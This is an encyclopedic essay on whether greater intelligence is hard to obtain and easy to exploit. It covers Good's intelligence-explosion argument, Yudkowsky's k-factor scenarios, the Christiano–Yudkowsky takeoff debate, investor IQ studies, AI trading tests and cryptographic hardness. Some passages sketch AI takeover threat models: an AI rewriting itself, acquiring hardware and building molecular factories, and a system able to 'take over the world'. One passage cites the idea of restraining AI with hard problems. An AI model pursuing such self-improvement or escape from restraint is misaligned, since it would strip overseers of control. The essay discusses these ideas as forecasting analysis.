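# Returns to intelligence: whether greater intelligence is hard to obtain and easy to exploit

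## Two questions about the returns to intelligence

The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves by being more intelligent, where intelligence means the general ability to learn, predict, plan and solve problems. The subject lies between economics and the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), and it matters most for forecasts of what very capable AI systems could do. Such forecasts depend on two questions. The first is how much computing power, energy, research labour or, in animals, evolutionary time a given gain in intelligence requires. The second is how much more an agent achieves with that gain.

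Nobody can measure either quantity for minds that do not yet exist. People argue instead from observable cases, such as financial markets, codes that resist attack, animal brains and scientific research. They often cite the same case for opposing conclusions, partly because most observations mix the two quantities. If a company doubles its research budget and its output hardly increases, it may have gained little extra talent for the money, or the extra talent may have had few opportunities to improve results.

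### From brain size to fitness

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates the two questions with an example from biology. A larger brain leads to more descendants only if the extra tissue improves the animal's thinking and the better thinking raises its fitness, or expected reproductive success. If biologists find that larger brains bring no extra descendants, the tissue may have added no ability, or it may have added a great deal that the animal could not turn into offspring. John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses to mark the far end of human ability, had one child and is his example of the second case.

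He illustrates each failure with everyday examples. The returns to intelligence can run out, just as someone whose rooms are already as bright as he likes will not use more light when bulbs get cheaper. An animal that already outwits deer gains nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly. To show how intelligence can be hard to obtain, he supposes that each meal needs one bun and one hot dog. Every bun takes one unit of labour, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 45 + 9 = 54 units. Even if buns took no labour, 54 units would not produce a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. Similarly, if one part of a brain scales this badly, improving the other parts helps little.

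Let I(x) be the intelligence that an investment x produces, and A(I) what an agent with that intelligence achieves. The return on the investment is then A′(I) × I′(x), and anyone who observes only investment and achievement learns only the product. If doubling the investment raises achievement by 10 per cent, intelligence may have risen by 10 per cent and achievement in proportion, or intelligence may have doubled and raised achievement by only 10 per cent. The difference matters for forecasting AI because developers can escape a limit on how large a brain the body can feed, but that would not help if greater intelligence had stopped raising achievement.

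### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

The best-known argument that greater intelligence is easy to obtain starts from the fact that intelligence helps to produce intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

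In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made the premises of the argument in Good's passage explicit. The argument requires that a machine more intelligent than its maker by some margin can make a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and that each successor can do the same. This rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the margin is 10 per cent and the thesis holds, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

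Chalmers listed ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or may correlate poorly with skill at design. The gains may also shrink, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted they would be a problem. He argued that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, separates inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. Nobody has measured how large that difference was, which weakens the example. Chalmers thought a more likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build successors.

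The thesis has had less scrutiny than its importance calls for. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called it the key issue and regretted that no commentator had focused on it. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers correctly answered that his definitions fix a minimum size for each increase, but this only moves the dispute to whether machines could keep making successors that improve by at least that much. He also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose a superteacher surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could produce still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that. A teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach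 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone cannot establish the conclusion. Support for it has to come from something particular to the design of machines.

Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. His version uses a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. G must be easy to increase by using G, and H must rise with it. These two conditions are close to the distinction between how hard intelligence is to obtain and how much it returns. But Chalmers required only that a large enough increase in G eventually produce any given level of H. An H that grew as the logarithm of G would meet this requirement. Each tenfold increase in G would then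 add only the same fixed amount to H, so H could grow slowly even during an explosion in G.

### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky framed the question of cognitive reinvestment, the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence, in terms of k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. With k at 0.5, a hundred neutrons produce fifty, then twenty-five, and the reaction dies out after a total of two hundred. With k above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, the first artificial reactor to go critical, ran in 1942 at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

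The pile's output grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and without them the multiplication factor would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the factor to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay before an investment yields a return therefore matters as much as the size of the return. For AI, the corresponding difference is between rewriting a program, which may yield a return at once, and building a chip factory. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, only borrowing the vocabulary, which he used to describe three positions.

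In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for it is that most interesting computational tasks need exponentially more computing as performance rises, because the number of possible solutions to search grows exponentially. A system that invests work w in improving itself would then get back log(w). If it reinvested that, it would get log(w + log(w)), and the sequence would converge almost immediately. For example, if w is one million and logarithms are to base 2, the system's performance is 19.93, and reinvesting that adds about 0.00003.

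The collapse depends on an unstated assumption, however. Adding log(w) to w treats one unit of better performance as worth one unit of work. If each unit of performance instead doubled the work that the system can do in a round, a system at 19.93 would do another million units of work in the next round. Its total work would double to two million, and its performance would rise by one unit. The same gain would follow in every later round, even though performance would still be the logarithm of work. The argument also assumes that the logarithmic curve stays fixed, but a system that found a better algorithm would move to a different curve.

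Yudkowsky's story of the fizzle also shifts from the difficulty of obtaining intelligence to the poor returns from having it. In the story, engineers build an AI as able as von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky conceded that his positions compress several independent dimensions into one line.

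If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, without collapsing or exploding. Proponents of this view see no reason why AIs should behave differently, and they expect any single AI to contribute a tiny share of progress in a world of seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had forecast that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. People would still have some time to react to growth that fast.

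In an "intelligence explosion" proper, k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. Proponents of the idea point to human evolution, which produced large gains in ability without exponentially more selection, and to the fact that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, then designs proteins that build molecular factories. The last step requires both that intelligence be easy to obtain and that whoever has it can use it to change the world quickly.

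### Diminishing in which unit

A small calculation shows the general form of the flaw in the logarithmic argument. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the number of steps an agent can manage at an overall success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). For 90 per cent overall success and 99 per cent accuracy per step, that is −0.10536/−0.01005 = 10.5, or ten steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it is −0.10536/−0.0010005 = 105.3, or 105 steps. Raising accuracy per step by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

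| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Longest chain at 90% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 1 step |
| 99% | 9 | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 1,053 steps |

If each row costs the same amount to reach from the one above, returns diminish steeply when measured in percentage points, stay constant in number of nines, and grow tenfold with each row in chain length. If each row costs ten times as much as the last, chain length rises roughly in proportion to spending. A claim of diminishing returns is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the units of output and cost.

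The factor of ten holds only while errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. A typist with a delete key, for example, gains much less from a tenfold drop in slips. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between errors can make the true figure much higher or lower. Sinha and colleagues found one such departure themselves when they gave language models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn. Without writing out any reasoning, the best model was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, that fall would have taken 69 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. Prompting the models to write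 out their reasoning first did not remove this effect, but it was absent in the "thinking" versions of the Qwen3 language models, which had been trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason before each answer.

Whether real tasks follow the formula is unsettled. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the usual data cannot support that either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same declining curve. The unit still matters under all these models, but the value of an extra nine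 of reliability differs between them.

Accuracy has a natural zero and maximum, but intelligence has no agreed unit, which is a problem for both sides. Chalmers granted that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked only that the measure match ordinary judgements of intelligence closely enough to keep the conclusion interesting. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, lists the quantity that grows as the first component of any such hypothesis. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where a more intelligent agent hits a smaller target among the possible outcomes with less computation. But he admitted that little of the historical record is expressed in those terms.

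Rescaling also moves the difficulty from one question to the other. Replacing a measure of intelligence with its logarithm makes each further unit harder to obtain and more valuable, but it doesn't change the investment or the achievement. Asking about a definite step between identifiable agents, such as from a typical researcher to the best one alive, avoids this problem. How much investment that step requires and what it brings are questions of fact on any scale.

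### Four combinations

Taken in that sense, "easy" and "hard" give four possibilities, and they lead to quite different forecasts.

If intelligence is both easy to obtain and easy to exploit, Good's intelligence explosion follows and changes the world while it is happening. Forecasters who believe both are true expect AI to go quickly from matching people to far exceeding them, so any precautions would have to be taken early. They also expect one developer's small lead to become decisive.

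If intelligence is easy to obtain but hard to exploit, machines quickly surpass the best human minds but achieve surprisingly little, because their work has to wait for experiments, construction, other people's consent or information that nobody has. Their test scores improve much more than economic output does. The idle von Neumanns are an example. This combination may not last, because AI research may itself be a task where extra intelligence helps little. If so, using AI to improve AI stalls, and further intelligence becomes hard to obtain too. The combination lasts only if intelligence helps much more with AI research than with most other work, or if cheap hardware makes AI more intelligent instead.

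If intelligence is hard to obtain and easy to exploit, there is no runaway growth, but there is a strong incentive to spend. Each improvement costs a lot and repays the investment, so capability depends on budgets, chips and electricity, and whoever can spend the most has the most capable systems. This roughly matches Yudkowsky's combustion scenario. Slow arrival would give people time to respond, but it would not make the eventual effects small.

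If intelligence is hard both to obtain and to exploit, AI becomes one technology among others. Developers stop paying for more intelligence because its price rises while its benefits fall. In the fizzle scenario, even progress in computer chips ends, because faster chips aren't useful enough to justify new factories.

The answer may differ by field, since the same gain in ability could be very valuable in one and worthless in another. This is a reason to examine cases one at a time.

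### When an analogy counts as evidence

Yudkowsky lists growth curves from biology, computing, economics and science, some exponential, some linear and some flat. He warns against picking the curve that fits one's existing beliefs about AI and declaring it the precedent. He argues that all the curves are true at once, so they must describe different parts of a single relation between many kinds of investment and many kinds of result. It is more useful to find what produced each curve and ask whether the same cause would apply to AI.

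He illustrates this with an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Computing speed had doubled about every 18 months, and Kurzweil's chart extended that trend past the point where machines would have a billion times the computing power of a brain. Yudkowsky objected that the trend had been produced by human engineers, who think at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on the chips they designed, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe that figure, but he kept the weaker conclusion that a trend which depended on human engineers should bend upward when the engineers get faster. He also acknowledged the opposing case, that anyone can count the transistors on a chip, whereas nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", and theorists can adjust them as they like. Anyone who appeals to a mechanism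 therefore needs some way to check it.

A case is evidence about AI to the extent that the cause of its result would also operate in AI. The case has to vary the same kind of input, so the results of an institution hiring more people of ordinary ability are weak evidence about the effects of making one mind more capable. Whatever flattened the curve must also constrain machines, as missing information would but a shortage of food would not. Someone must have chosen the unit of achievement before seeing the shape of the curve. A regular pattern within the human range may not continue above it. In nearly every case on record, the agents could not rebuild their own minds; Yudkowsky points out that essentially constant human brains produced all known technological progress. Such cases can help show how hard a step is and what it yields, but they don't directly measure k for a mind that can redesign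 itself. Estimating that value also requires a model of the feedback.

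## Financial markets and the profit from being smarter

Financial markets offer a fairly direct test of the returns to intelligence. Everyone agrees in advance that money is the measure of success, traders differ widely in ability, and exchanges record the results. But traders compete with one another, so the profit from a clever idea depends on how many other people have had it.

### Why prices are hard to beat

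The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices fully reflect the available information. Eugene Fama gave it its classic statement in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970). "Available information" means past prices in the weak version, all public information in the semi-strong version, and private information as well in the strong version. If a public report showed that a $100 share would be worth $110 next week, readers would buy until the price was close to $110. After that, the price would move only on news that nobody has yet. An efficient price can therefore turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the error.

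Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that markets cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, investors could not recover the cost of research and would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect no research, and the first person to resume it would profit. A market settles between these extremes, with just enough mispricing to cover the cost of the research.

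In their model, each trader either pays c to learn about a share or infers what he can from its price, which random changes in supply blur. Traders switch between the two until

c = (1/2a) × ln(V₀/V₁),

where a measures their dislike of risk, V₀ is the variance of the share's value for someone who sees only the price, and V₁ is the variance for someone who has paid. Suppose 1/2a is $10,000 and research costs $1,000. The ratio is then e^0.1, so traders who see only the price face about 10.5 per cent more variance. If the cost falls to $100, they face only 1 per cent more. Cheap research makes prices more accurate and leaves less to gain from doing it. Both groups end up equally well off after costs, and only a trader who can learn the same things for less than everyone else comes out ahead.

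### Efficient relative to whom

Yudkowsky calls a market efficient relative to a particular trader if that trader cannot predict which way its prices will move on average. He compares this to asking a superintelligent machine how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. The answer will be off by some amount, but a person has no grounds for expecting it to be 10 per cent too low, because the machine will have considered any reason the person could think of. Share prices may be efficient relative to an amateur but not relative to the best hedge fund manager, and economists do not claim that they are efficient relative to a superintelligence. The failure of clever people to beat the market is therefore weak evidence about what a far more intelligent trader could do.

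A price can also be predictably wrong without anyone being able to profit from the error. Yudkowsky calls such a price inefficient but inexploitable. Suppose 20,000 optimists want the 10,000 houses for sale in an oil town, while professional investors correctly expect house prices to fall. With shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them and buy them back later for less, and their selling would lower the price. They cannot do this with houses, so the optimists set the price. Underpriced houses are rare even in this town, because any investor who spots one can buy it.

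Fees and rules can also keep traders from correcting a wrong price. Before the 2016 US presidential election, bets on the site PredictIt implied a 60 per cent chance that Hillary Clinton would win, while bets on the larger site Betfair implied 80 per cent. Buying Clinton for 60 cents on PredictIt and Trump for 20 cents on Betfair would have returned a dollar for 80 cents if either won, a gain of 25 per cent. But Americans could not legally use Betfair, and PredictIt capped each bet at $850 and took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals. After taxes, Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 by betting on Clinton.

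He extends the idea to institutions. In a simplified model of academic research, scientists take up any project that promises enough citations, and funders pay for whatever brings them prestige. A cheap treatment that would help millions but bring neither citations nor prestige goes unstudied. A scientist who cares only about patients can see the opportunity but cannot get funding. The system is full of flaws that no individual inside it can gain by correcting. Someone who achieves nothing there may have understood the problem well, and greater intelligence would help them only if they used it to find a way around the obstacle, such as another source of money.

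### What ability earns investors

The best direct evidence on ability and investment comes from Finland, where conscripts take a 120-question intelligence test, usually at 19 or 20. In *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) matched two decades of scores to the men's share trades and holdings from 1995 to late 2002. Most of the men took the test years before they traded, so success in the market cannot have raised their scores. The army sorts scores into nine bands, and the researchers compared the top band, about 4 per cent of the population, with the bottom four combined.

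The top band's portfolios returned 14.84 per cent a year, 2.2 percentage points more than those of the below-average group. Over 30 years, a gap of that size would leave the top-band investor with about 79 per cent more money. But the evidence is only suggestive, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time. Giving more weight to days when more of each group's members held shares widened the gap to 4.9 points, which chance would produce about 1 per cent of the time. The gap widened because the lower scorers had tended to be in the market at the wrong times. Men with above-median scores bought technology shares in large numbers until the second half of 1999, after which men with below-median scores dominated the buying, around the peak of the technology bubble. The eight years of data include only one such bubble, so the larger gap may not hold in other periods.

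*Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (2009), an earlier version of the study, examined individual purchases. Shares that the top band had bought two days earlier beat the below-average group's purchases from the same day by 4.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, or about 11 per cent a year. The advantage was negligible for purchases more than a month old, and the paper found no clear skill in choosing what to sell. No one could have earned the 11 per cent, because it assumes a new portfolio every day. The average investor who traded immediately faced a gap of 0.97 per cent between the buying and selling prices. Covering that gap would take 22 days of gains at 4.4 basis points, and the advantage had faded by then.

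Smarter investors gained partly by avoiding mistakes. Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2012), in *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice*, found that people with high IQ scores were less likely to own actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, and preferred the cheapest funds of each type. They also spread their risks better. According to CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012), a summary of a companion study, investors in the lowest IQ band earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less than those in the highest at the same level of risk. This benefit soon runs out, because someone who already pays the lowest fees and holds a well-spread portfolio has no more such mistakes to avoid.

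Picking better shares has no such obvious limit. Grinblatt and colleagues attributed the difference in purchases to good choices by high scorers rather than bad ones by low scorers. Whether the high scorers beat the market is less clear. An index that capped each company's weight at a tenth returned 12.4 per cent a year, about what the below-average group earned, but the ordinary Helsinki index did better because Nokia's shares rose so much.

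### Why skill does not reach a fund's customers

Professional fund managers have more training and better data than former conscripts, yet their customers rarely benefit. S&P Dow Jones Indices reported in its *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* for 2024 that 65 per cent of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 that year. In every category of shares and bonds it covered, most funds failed to beat their index over 15 years.

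Fund managers can be skilled even if their investors earn no more than they would in an index fund. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, pointed out that investors move their money to managers with good records, and that each extra dollar is harder to invest well because large orders push prices against the buyer and good ideas run out. Money keeps arriving until the expected return after fees is no better than an index fund's. More skill then leads to a larger fund and more fees, but not to higher returns for investors. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, therefore measured skill by multiplying each fund's performance before fees by the money it managed. They estimated that the average fund took about $3.2 million a year out of the markets.

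The return on a trade depends partly on its size. Suppose a trader correctly predicts that a share will return 2 percentage points more than the market expects. Every million dollars she invests raises the price she pays on the whole order by 0.01 per cent, so if she invests q million dollars, she earns (2 − 0.01q) per cent on it. A better forecaster starts with an advantage of 4 points.

| Sum traded | Return, 2-point advantage | Profit | Return, 4-point advantage | Profit |
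|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1.9% | $0.19m | 3.9% | $0.39m |
| $100m | 1.0% | $1m | 3.0% | $3m |
| $200m | 0% | $0 | 2.0% | $4m |
| $300m | −1.0% | −$3m | 1.0% | $3m |
| $400m | −2.0% | −$8m | 0% | $0 |

The better forecaster earns 3.9 per cent on $10 million and nothing on $400 million. Her largest possible profit is $4 million, four times the weaker forecaster's. Under these assumptions, the return on each dollar falls as she trades more, but the largest possible profit rises with the square of the forecasting advantage. Competition removes most of that profit. If nine traders share the 2-point forecast and each chooses the order size that maximizes his own profit, together they buy $180 million, the return falls to 0.2 per cent, and each makes $40,000 instead of the $1 million he would have made alone. Many copies of one AI system, trading separately on the same forecast, would reduce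 one another's profits in the same way.

The Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a trading firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, is the clearest sign that markets are not efficient relative to everyone. Cornell (2020), in *Medallion Fund*, calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, at 63.3 per cent a year before fees. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 31 years at that rate, even for the best record among thousands of funds. The sum is hypothetical because the firm pays out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. At 63.3 per cent a year, $10 billion left to grow would pass $1.3 trillion within ten years, far more than the fund's strategies could absorb. The record also does not measure intelligence alone, because the firm has fast computers and decades of carefully cleaned data.

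### AI systems as traders

An AI system that reliably beat the market would be strong evidence that greater intelligence is still profitable in financial markets, but the public tests have been too short to show that any system does. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran for about 17 days in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model about 5 per cent. The other four lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60 per cent. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of US shares and prediction-market contracts for 50 days at live prices. Models that ranked higher in general use did not reliably trade better.

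How long a test must last depends on the ratio of a trader's average yearly gain over a benchmark to the typical yearly variation in that gain. If the ratio is r, the average gain after T years will be about r√T standard errors above zero, and statisticians usually require at least two. A trader with a ratio of 0.5, which is good for a professional, needs 16 years. The ratio would have to exceed about 4.5 to pass in 50 trading days, and 9 to pass in 17 days of round-the-clock trading. Even the Finnish gap of 2.2 points, an average over thousands of investors, would have needed about ten years of data to pass.

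Comparing many models makes a lucky winner likely. If 21 models had no skill and their results were independent, the best would still finish about 1.9 standard errors above the average. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this problem by scoring many separate questions.

Researchers can get longer records by running models on old prices, but a model may have learned what happened next from its training text. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested published strategies on up to two decades of prices and more than 100 shares. The advantages reported in earlier studies, mostly from short periods and a few shares, shrank sharply. All these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and anyone with a profitable trading system would have good reason to keep it private.

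### Does competition make AI progress gradual?

Some people apply the efficient-market argument beyond finance. They argue that natural selection would already have produced any easy gain in brainpower, or that competing AI developers will make any easy gain in capability before it can grow into a large one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its account of the AI dispute with a 2008 debate, in which Hanson expected AI to develop gradually through many separate inventions, as industry had.

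The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the competitive argument in 2018 and defended it against Yudkowsky in a written exchange in 2021. He reasoned that if it is worth spending some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have trained one that could merely transform the economy. Somebody would have built that earlier system, because its owner would have had six months of extraordinary profits. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

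Christiano did expect sudden gains in fields where few people had spent much. Before the AI company DeepMind took up the board game Go, individual programmers had written many of the best Go programs, which improved by roughly one handicap stone a year. DeepMind brought a large team and far more computing power. Christiano estimated that its program AlphaZero ended up about ten years ahead of the trend. He thought such a sudden gain was much less likely in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

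Yudkowsky replied that AI research lacks the conditions that make share prices efficient. Investors can compete for a profit only if they know where it lies, and important inventions have often come from directions that few people took seriously. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, did not follow a series of slightly slower aeroplanes. Somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He also expected regulation to stop earlier systems from earning much, since designing a vaccine can take a day while getting permission to sell it takes years. Developers might therefore build an AI that can rapidly improve itself without large profits beforehand to show that it was near.

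AI research resembles Yudkowsky's example of the housing market. Nobody can sell short an overrated line of research, so developers may waste money on one for years. But any developer who recognises an underrated line and has the money can pursue it, just as a buyer can snap up an underpriced house. Christiano's argument is therefore sound for improvements that several rich developers can recognise, but weak for those that look unpromising until somebody makes them work. He conceded that AI laboratories' failures to invest in larger models looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, but he saw more evidence on the other side.

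Events since 2021 test the two views only partly, because both men expected near-term trends to continue. Christiano has done better on investment. He imagined that spending on AI would reach trillions of dollars before the most dramatic changes, with revenues probably on the same scale. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is $725 billion, a large fraction of Christiano's figure, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

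The pace of progress also fits Christiano's view fairly well. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90 per cent faster than before. The index showed no single great leap, although averaging over many tests hides jumps in any one of them. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that developers train to reason before answering. OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one with similar scores four months later. Rivals evidently copy a demonstrated improvement quickly. Christiano's argument also requires them to find improvements soon after they become affordable, and the episode is weaker evidence for that.

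Two of Christiano's more specific expectations failed. He suggested that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, might start at less than $10 million a year in value and then double annually, which would give at most $160 million after four years. Anthropic reported in *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025) that its competing product, Claude Code, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the high mark-up on Nvidia's AI chips and that the company would lose ground to other businesses exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96.2 billion by July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Revenue does not measure the mark-up, but Nvidia still led the market after five years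 of competition for a very visible profit.

The best test of the two views is how fast the economy grows before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and its result is not yet known. Christiano expects growth to rise far above its current rate by then, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to stay near its trend until very late. World output grew by a little over 3 per cent in 2025, a rate at which doubling takes more than 20 years. Such growth is compatible with both views while people still direct most AI research. If AI systems took over that research and improved rapidly while the economy was still growing at 3 per cent, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's argument.

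## Cryptography and problems built to resist intelligence

In financial markets, rivals limit what a clever trader can earn. The limit seems firmer in cryptography, the study of codes and digital signatures, because the problem itself is too hard for everyone who attempts it. A good cipher keeps out a brilliant attacker as reliably as a dull one. If most important tasks are like breaking a cipher, a far more intelligent agent would achieve little more than people do.

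### One-way functions and security in bits

Most modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, calculations that are easy to carry out and very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 on paper and get 2,021,027. Someone who has only 2,021,027 and tries the primes in order must test 169 of them to find one that divides it. Lengthening both primes by a digit barely slows the multiplication but makes this search at least seven times as long. In RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic, each user publishes the product of two secret primes hundreds of digits long. Anyone who could recover the primes could read that user's messages.

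Other ciphers use one secret key that sender and receiver share. The most common is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose shortest key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possible keys of that length. Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by its security level in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs. If no known attack is faster than trying every key, a 128-bit key gives 128 bits of security. Reducing the security level by one bit halves the number of operations an attacker needs.

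At a trillion keys a second, trying 2^64 keys takes 213 days, 2^80 takes 38,000 years and 2^128 takes about 11 billion billion years. Computers a million times faster would still need 11 trillion years to try 2^128 keys. The defender can cancel that speedup by adding 20 bits to the key, since 2^20 is about a million, and the longer key hardly slows encryption.

People argue from such figures that intelligence has limits no cleverness can remove. If the work doubles with each added bit for any reasoner, a million times more thinking lets an agent solve problems only about 20 bits larger. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, makes a strong form of this argument. It objects that intelligence has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that covers every possible solver. It recommends building restraints on AI out of hard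 problems, and predicts that naturally occurring hard problems will constrain AI systems anyway.

### What mathematicians have proved

The one-time pad is an unbreakable cipher, as the mathematician C. E. Shannon showed in a proof published in 1949. Its key is a string of random digits that is as long as the message and used only once. The sender adds each key digit to a message digit and drops any tens, so a message digit of 7 and a key digit of 5 give 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message digit, because all ten key digits were equally likely and so every message digit had the same chance of producing a 2. No amount of computing helps, because the eavesdropper lacks information, as does a forecaster whose evidence does not settle the outcome.

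The proof holds only if its conditions are met, including that no pad is reused. In the 1940s Soviet agencies used some pads twice, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic. The pad is also inconvenient, because the two parties must first exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they will encrypt with it.

The systems that let strangers communicate securely online rest on conjecture instead. The main conjecture is that two classes of problem, P and NP, are different. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Factoring is in NP, because multiplying the factors checks them. If P and NP were the same class, one-way functions could not exist. Almost all specialists believe that the classes differ, but nobody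 has proved it, as Pebblebed concedes.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that RSA is safe. It would show that no fast method solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key that users generate. Factoring is probably not one of those hardest problems, so it could be easy even if P and NP differ. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, though nobody has yet built one large enough.

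Many of the proposed replacements for RSA use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find the shortest step from one grid point to another. For some lattice schemes, mathematicians have proved that breaking a random key is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a related problem. They believe that the related problem is hard, but they haven't proved it. Except for the one-time pad and a few related schemes, security levels are therefore based on the best attack published so far.

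### How confident estimates have fared

In 1977 *Scientific American* challenged its readers to factor a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, had estimated that such a task would take quadrillions of years. About 600 volunteers factored the number in 1994 after eight months' work on some 1,600 computers. Computers had become much faster, but mathematicians had also invented factoring methods that needed far fewer steps. Longer numbers restored RSA's security, and a common RSA key today has 617 digits.

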